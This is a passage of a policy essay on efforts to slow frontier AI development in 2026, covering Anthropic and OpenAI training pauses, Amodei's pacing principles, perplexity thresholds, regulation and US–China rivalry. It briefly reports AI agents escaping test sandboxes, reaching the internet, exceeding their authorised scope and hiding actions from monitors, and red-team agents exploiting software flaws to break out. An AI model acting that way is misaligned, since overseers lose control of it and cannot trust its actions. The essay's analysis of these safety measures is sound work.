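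Before Anthropic published its results, rumours spread that existing encryption was broken, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why the company had allowed this "uncontrolled fear cycle". More false alarms like this could make people slower to respond to a real one.

The agencies cannot be sure that the new methods will last either. Anthropic said its findings had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The NSA therefore wants systems with *cryptographic agility*, meaning that their owners can quickly switch algorithms. This is another example of Collingridge's corrigibility. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency wants buyers to pay for spare processing power and memory that future algorithms may need. Some equipment has security keys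 built into its hardware that may be impossible to change after purchase, so its owners may have to replace it.

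## How AI developers slow themselves down

Frontier developers usually slow down because of a warning sign, such as an agent escaping from a test, or because a model falls short of a safety standard. They can delay training, hold back a release, or move staff and computing power from making models more capable to making them safer.

These responses affect the pace of AI differently. Delaying training postpones the next model. Delaying a release protects the public, but the developer's researchers can still use the model to help build its successor. Moving staff slows work on capability and speeds up work on safeguards.

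Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg story, describes an early case from February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than feared, and Anthropic released it. Most of the delays in 2026 were longer, and several stopped training as well as release.

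### Amodei's case for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he wanted every frontier developer to treat as if its own agents had carried it out.

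The idea of a pause goes back at least to 2023, and Amodei thinks it made little sense then because researchers could not have done much with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models have these abilities, so researchers can learn from them what goes wrong in training and how to prevent it. If slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by a year or two, Amodei believes that using the time to advance alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

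That is a good reason to think alignment researchers would gain more from a delay now than in 2023, but it is less convincing for institutions. Amodei also wants more time for public debate, and lawmakers could have used more time in 2023 too, when the EU was still deciding how its AI Act should treat general-purpose models.

A year or two is also a far longer delay than any company has accepted on its own. If a critical level of capability is two years away, developers would have to cut their pace by a third to postpone it by one year. Amodei's plan therefore requires more than one company to take part. Anthropic has committed by itself to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

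Amodei (2026) also expects restraint to spread through competition for staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then join the race as well as copying the safety practices, which is not worthwhile if even the best practices are inadequate.

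Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain why he thinks powerful AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it could not. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant country would be desirable. The worry about authoritarian states would not count against such a pause, but the other two reasons still might.

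### The main delays of 2026

Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which is called *pretraining*. They then train it with *reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

| When | Developer | What it delayed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | About 4 months | Too dangerous for the public |
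| From July | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier RL training | Several weeks | Claude's break-ins during tests |
| From August 7 | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Varied by project | Possibly critical hacking ability |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | 2 weeks | Time to secure research systems and expand monitoring |
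| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | At least 10 days | Need for more evidence of alignment |
| September 20–October 1 | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent in training reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Better protection of weights and better alignment |
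| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | First step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement |

#### OpenAI

Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the August 7 pause one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards required for different abilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed a wider slowdown to this and the Hugging Face attack. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development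 after cyberattack* (2026).

OpenAI decided project by project what could restart. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra projects had to wait until the company moved them to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work had priority. The company restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

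Unlike a two-week pause, the new monitoring doesn't end, so it may slow OpenAI for longer than the pauses did. It adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. With the same chips, a year's worth of that work would take more than 14 months. OpenAI can buy more chips, and much of its research depends on other things, so the effect on its overall pace is probably smaller.

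The September pause seems to have been useful. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings to escape from isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI published these findings on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and says it fixed the flaws.

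Eleven days may not have been enough to find everything. The day before that post, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

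The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker than the evidence on the training pauses. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by Reuters in September, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's delay is the longest in the table, but it did not stop training. The technology blog Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". How well holding back a model protects the public depends on how well the company secures it, and the same blog notes that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

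Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, though no incident caused the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic plans to wait longer if security and alignment are still not good enough in January.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and used on computers with tightly restricted access. Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

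### How much a delay is worth

Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score on its Capabilities Index was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about 1.6 points of progress if all other work stops, or 0.8 points if half of the usual progress continues. Anthropic may also recover some of that loss, because a run that starts in January can use methods its researchers worked out in November and December. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses together lost just under one point, or less if other research continued.

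A difference of six weeks would be hard to see in the public trend, because release dates often shift by weeks for ordinary reasons. It matters more in competition. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase about half of a three-month lead.

If capability doubles every four months and the capacity to check it doubles every 12 months, halting capability growth completely for six weeks would lower the ratio between them by only about 8 percent. Moving staff to checking could do more, because a lasting speedup in that work would make the ratio grow more slowly. Nobody knows how large a speedup 100 or 200 more people could achieve.

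The 14-day wait delays research only slightly when each new model is only slightly better than the last. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can still use older models to improve capability, and they can use the new one for safety and security work once the company has judged it safe to use internally. The wait sets capability research back by about 1.3 days if the new model would make that research 10 percent faster, and by seven days if the model would make it twice as fast. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when recursive self-improvement is strongest, which is also when people most need time to study a new model before it helps build another.

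### Can outsiders tell that a company has slowed down?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), suggests that Anthropic could fake a delay in an innocent-looking way if it had just finished pretraining some models and was about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. That is plausible, since three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October.

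There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on October 26 in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in the filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing does not show when the run would otherwise have begun or how much work continues in the meantime.

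The 14-day wait would be even harder to check. Anthropic draws the line between capability research and safety research, but some projects are both. Teaching a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Evaluators inside the company could check which projects used a new model and when. But Mowshowitz says developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

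Companies face the same problem with one another. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before moving past each level of capability.

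OpenAI wants to base those levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure, which could make a slowdown visible to others. Outsiders would still need to test the models on text that was not in the training data, because a model that has memorized a text can predict it well without being more capable. Tech Trenches adds that the proposal has no numerical thresholds, no timetable and nobody to enforce it.

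### New products during the slowdown

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI began to release Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after pausing some of the work on it. Tech Trenches concludes that a training run nobody can see was delayed, while whatever brings in revenue this quarter arrived on schedule.

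The slowdown may be real, even though the release dates are awkward for the companies. Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models, and the ones Anthropic released in the autumn were trained earlier. A delay in pretraining should show up in 2027's models. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But the releases do show that the companies have so far avoided most of the commercial sacrifice a slowdown could involve.

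### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and according to The Next Web, the new version commits the company only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

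One argument for the change is that a promise a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance, and that keeping it while less careful rivals went ahead might not make the world safer. But outsiders could tell if Anthropic broke the old pledge, and they have no such test for Amodei's statement that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

In November, Anthropic slowed down without the old pledge and without waiting for its rivals. That counts in its favour, particularly as Tech Trenches had criticised an earlier offer to slow down only if every competitor did the same. But a company that will pause only while it is ahead can pause no longer than its lead lasts. Two six-week delays would use up nearly all of a three-month lead, yet fall far short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

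### How investors reacted

Before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the company told investors that safety could reduce their returns. It warned in the risk section of its S-1 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It still raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

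On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the S-1 had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares.

The timing of the rise fits that explanation fairly well. Tech Trenches puts the gain that morning at about 7 percent. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report citing CNBC, gives 5 percent for the day, a figure probably taken before the close. More than half of the gain therefore seems to have come after investors had time to read the essay.

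The essay also contained good news for shareholders. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped up this work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading, so investors may have seen the passage as a sign of how much business Claude could win. Some may also have liked his proposals for regulation, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford safety requirements more easily than a smaller rival. The amount investors expected six weeks to cost Anthropic was too small to outweigh their other reasons to buy.

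## How laws, public opposition and treaties could slow development

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. A law that binds every frontier developer in a country would remove that disadvantage against domestic rivals, and a treaty could remove it against foreign ones. Voters can push for such laws, and local opponents can slow development directly by blocking the data centres it needs.

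Some rules require safety work, such as tests, audits or better security. They slow a company only if the work holds up something else, so a two-week test causes no delay if it ends before the launch is ready. Other rules limit the speed of development, so a company has to wait even if it has finished all its safety work. People often use "pacing" for both kinds of rule, which is one reason the debate is confusing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack its supporters for things those supporters don't want.

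### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company could keep all of these safety commitments and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

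The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei notes that it advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed two weeks earlier. The accord could still matter later, because a limit on the speed of AI development would need someone inside the companies to check compliance.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

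1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
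4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would either cap the computing power that companies spend on capability, or block models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match.

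Rules on risk assessments, audits and evaluators require safety work rather than slower development, although the power to block a model could cause long delays. The waiting period directly limits the speed of development. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, and a threshold slows development only while safety lags behind capabilities.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law Amodei wants would apply only to frontier companies. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which he gives no values. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the law.

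Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

### How much a waiting period would slow development

Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each generation of models, using the previous generation from the first day. If a law makes it wait 60 days each time, and it can do nothing useful during the wait, each generation takes 180 days and the pace falls by a third. The pace would fall by less if the company could do some useful work while it waited.

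As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, researchers could keep working with the older model, so the real effect would be smaller. If the new model makes them twice as fast, they do as much during the 60-day wait as they would in 30 days with the new model. A generation then takes 150 days, and the pace falls by 20 percent. If the new model makes them only 25 percent faster, a generation takes 132 days and the pace falls by 9 percent.

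A 90-day wait could cut the pace of development by at most 43 percent. If AI shortened each generation to 60 days, a 60-day wait could cut the pace by up to half. A fixed wait therefore restrains a company more as its development cycle gets shorter, but a two-week test would have little effect at either speed.

The rule's effect depends on which models count as significantly more capable. A company could avoid the waiting period by releasing many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, supports the idea but wants a longer wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he estimates that even a rule covering every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He regards Anthropic's own 14-day version as useful practice.

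### Limits on computing power and on risk

Lifland's colleagues would rather limit the compute that goes into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies report how they use their chips and let an independent auditor verify the reports. Companies would then cap the share used for capabilities research at, for example, 15 percent. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on this research, so the cap would cut its research compute by more than three quarters. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety.

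The cap would constrain the company every day, even when no new model was about to appear, but the company would still earn money from its chips. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The main weakness is again that capability research is hard to distinguish from safety research.

The AI Futures Project has also discussed a cap on monthly risk. If a regulator allowed a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, the risk would add up to about 1.2 percent over a year and nearly 6 percent over five years. A company whose next step would exceed the cap would have to make it safer or delay it. This limits the risk of catastrophe directly and allows fast progress whenever progress is safe. But nobody can tell a monthly risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, so in practice the regulator would be enforcing somebody's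 judgment of the risk.

Amodei's capability thresholds have a similar problem. They rely on a *safety case*, a company's argument that its model will not cause serious harm or escape control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make such a case convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might then approve models that should not pass. Westover also thinks thresholds slow development too late, when the danger is already close and efforts to slow down may work less well than expected. A waiting period or compute cap slows development earlier, but it does so even if the danger turns out not to exist.

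### Thresholds based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different threshold on November 22. Developers would agree on a first limit, measured partly by perplexity, and would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

Language models predict text in small pieces called *tokens*. If a model gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

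log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. The log-perplexities below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and the other two columns follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

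| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

OpenAI measured these scores on parts of its internal code that it had kept out of training. Small differences in the score seem to go with large differences in ability, but nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the 0.68–0.70 range is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants developers to adopt, and he announced no agreement between companies in his essay.

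Unlike a 60-day wait, Pachocki's perplexity limit would last until researchers reached the milestone, which could take months or many years.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. They divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models each give a particular word a probability of one quarter. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although both models predict it equally well. Davidmanheim thinks a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy. Measuring perplexity per character of the same text would remove most of the distortion.

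Perplexity measures only pretraining, which is a harder problem to fix. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Over that period, time horizons grew more than sixtyfold, mostly because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

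Zach Stein-Perlman adds, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, that a company that had reached the limit could keep discovering better training methods. Capabilities could then jump if the limit were lifted or a rival stole the methods. This is a good argument for limiting research as well as finished models. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would help with reinforcement learning but not with methods that a company has discovered and not yet used.

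### OpenAI's adjustable ceiling

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They said even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit.

OpenAI's ceiling would stop even a safe system if it was too much more capable than people, whereas Amodei's thresholds would let a company build a system of any capability once it had shown that the system was safe. OpenAI has not said how to measure that gap in capability. Perplexity alone cannot do it, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how much better than people it plans or persuades.

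The proposal is still a change for OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. A ceiling binding on all countries would raise the same difficulty. OpenAI still argues for building smarter AI, so its ceiling would probably start well above current models.

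### Who writes the rules and who obeys them

Critics call Anthropic's support for regulation an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes the rules to hurt its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge in 2025. The charge gained support in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public and voters distrust the industry.

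The charge that Anthropic seeks rules to protect its lead is more plausible for some rules than for others. Audits and evaluators have fixed costs, which a rich company can bear more easily than a smaller one. A common ceiling on capability helps followers, who can catch up while the leader waits. A waiting period mainly restrains the company with the strongest new model. A ceiling and a waiting period would be odd rules for Anthropic to ask for if it wanted only to protect its lead, though it could still benefit from influence over the agency that sets the details.

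Unequal compliance may be the bigger problem. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but cannot see how to write the requirement to stop xAI, Meta or even Anthropic from gaming it. The law would then slow a careful company that did the work more than a careless one that only filled in the forms.

A required wait is easier to define but no easier to check, because the forbidden work happens inside the company. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must know what all the chips are being used for, because a company could break almost any limit on research by using chips that nobody monitors.

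Companies could also agree on limits among themselves, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat such an agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research gives only partial protection, so companies may need Congress to create an exemption.

### What voters want and what Congress can pass

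*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which 67 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed down. The plan is by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk. The figures on safety rules match a Gallup survey from spring 2025, so they probably predate the incidents of 2026.

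These polls show broad support for caution, but not for any particular limit. Someone who would accept slower progress in exchange for safety rules may still oppose a ban, or may care more about prices and health care when voting. 80,000 Hours ranks AI fourth or fifth among the issues that moved voters in November's congressional elections.

Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which 80,000 Hours thinks is achievable. But Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take about 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, have better prospects. Both require safety work or disclosure but don't limit the speed of development.

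### Opposition to data centres

Local campaigns can slow AI development without a vote in Congress. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, reported that local opposition blocked $18 billion worth of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. The delayed projects, which made up most of the total value, could still go ahead.

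Most of these campaigns were about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of open land. The opponents might object equally to a warehouse or a power station. A developer can often satisfy them by paying for its own power supply or choosing another site. These changes don't address fears about superintelligence, and AI development continues at nearly the same pace.

The two concerns can still support the same policy. In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on AI data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. If it lasted, the moratorium could slow development considerably, because companies could no longer avoid restrictions by moving to another county. But it would restrict the chips that serve hospitals and schools as well as those that train new models, and companies might build abroad. A cap on capability research would target the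 danger far better, though local residents have little reason to campaign for one.

### Recombinant DNA and nuclear power

Scientists have paused their own work before. In July 1974, eleven researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might gain new resistance to antibiotics, make toxins or carry genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

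In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, but continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

The moratorium lasted only about seven months, and it worked partly because it was narrow. Researchers knew which experiments to avoid and what they had to work out before resuming. Many of them depended on the same public funders, and hardly anyone was selling products yet. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, which should make agreement easier, but they have billions of dollars of revenue at stake. They also lack anything like a sealed laboratory that they trust to contain a more capable model.

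Nuclear power shows how an accident can lead to a much longer slowdown. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The American regulator stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year, then required changes at plants already under construction. The changes delayed those plants, and high interest rates made each extra year expensive. At 10 percent interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of construction becomes a debt of $1.61 after five years and $2.59 after ten.

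But the decline had begun before the accident. Construction costs were already rising quickly, and demand for electricity had been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident. Public fear and stricter rules further weakened a business that was already weak. The business case for frontier AI is still strong, so a comparable accident might slow AI development less, unless the new rules were much stricter.

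### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

The best-known attempt to pause AI development failed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No major developer paused on these terms, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that summer.

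The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) came from people inside the companies. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research would require. They did not ask for a pause or set a date.

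That makes the statement easier to sign, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence of support for an actual slowdown than it looks. But the statement does address how rivals could check that the others have paused, a problem the 2023 letter left largely open. Without such checks, a pause is of little use. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that companies should start designing mechanisms for these checks before the government gets involved.

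### The United States and China

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. At the end of November, Amodei described the result as a hotline and encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline may help contain an accident, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

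Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much that matters. Amodei wants coordination with China, but Lifland reads Amodei's essay as implying that the US can make the risks very small by slowing down alone. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, far longer than America's lead. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

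Slowing American AI development would also slow China's somewhat. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. ChinaTalk concludes that US limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

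Suppose China is 6.5 months behind and the US halves its pace. If China keeps its old pace, it catches up after 13 months, and by then the US has delayed its own progress by 6.5 months. If China slows half as much as the US does, it needs 26 months to catch up, and the delay is 13 months.

Amodei hopes for a year or two of extra time. If the United States slowed down alone, it might just gain one year, provided that China depends heavily on American work and Americans are willing to give up their whole lead. It could not gain the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary. The two disagree mainly about how long alignment research will take, and neither has strong evidence about that.

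## How rivalry turns danger into haste

A country that slows down alone has to give up part of its lead, and a government that takes the dangers of AI seriously may be especially unwilling to do that, because the abilities that make a system dangerous usually make it powerful too. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can probably also break into an enemy's. News of such a model gives a government reason to be careful, but also to stay ahead of its rivals.

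What people fear most partly determines which reason prevails. Those who mainly fear an accident, such as a system escaping control, have good reason to go slower, while those who mainly fear what a rival would do with a working system have good reason to get there first. Many people fear both. In the essay that called for pacing, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*.

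### The prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players, A and B, does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this game to present a view they reject, that countries should hurry to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

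| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races, B reasons the same way, and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise the payoffs, first lowering the value of racing against a racer from 2 to 1 because of the danger. This does not change what either player should do, since 1 is still better than 0. A race can become much more dangerous without changing either side's best choice, as long as both would rather race than lose.

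They next lower the value of winning alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may bring less power than racers hope. A then gains nothing by racing against a rival who holds back, but racing never does worse than holding back. A player with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

Only their last change removes the dilemma. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would lower the risks and bring benefits of its own. Each side now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. If q is the probability that B holds back, A should hold back when 5q > 3q + (1 − q), that is, when q is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the exact threshold is only illustrative.

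The dilemma disappears, then, when each side values holding back together more than winning alone. A penalty can have the same effect. In the original table, a treaty that took 3 units from anyone who raced would leave 1 for racing alone and −1 for racing against a rival who also raced, so holding back would be better whatever the other side did. Enough danger would also remove the reason to race against a rival who was racing, but only if people came to see a race between the two sides as worse than letting the other side win.

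### An AI race with real players

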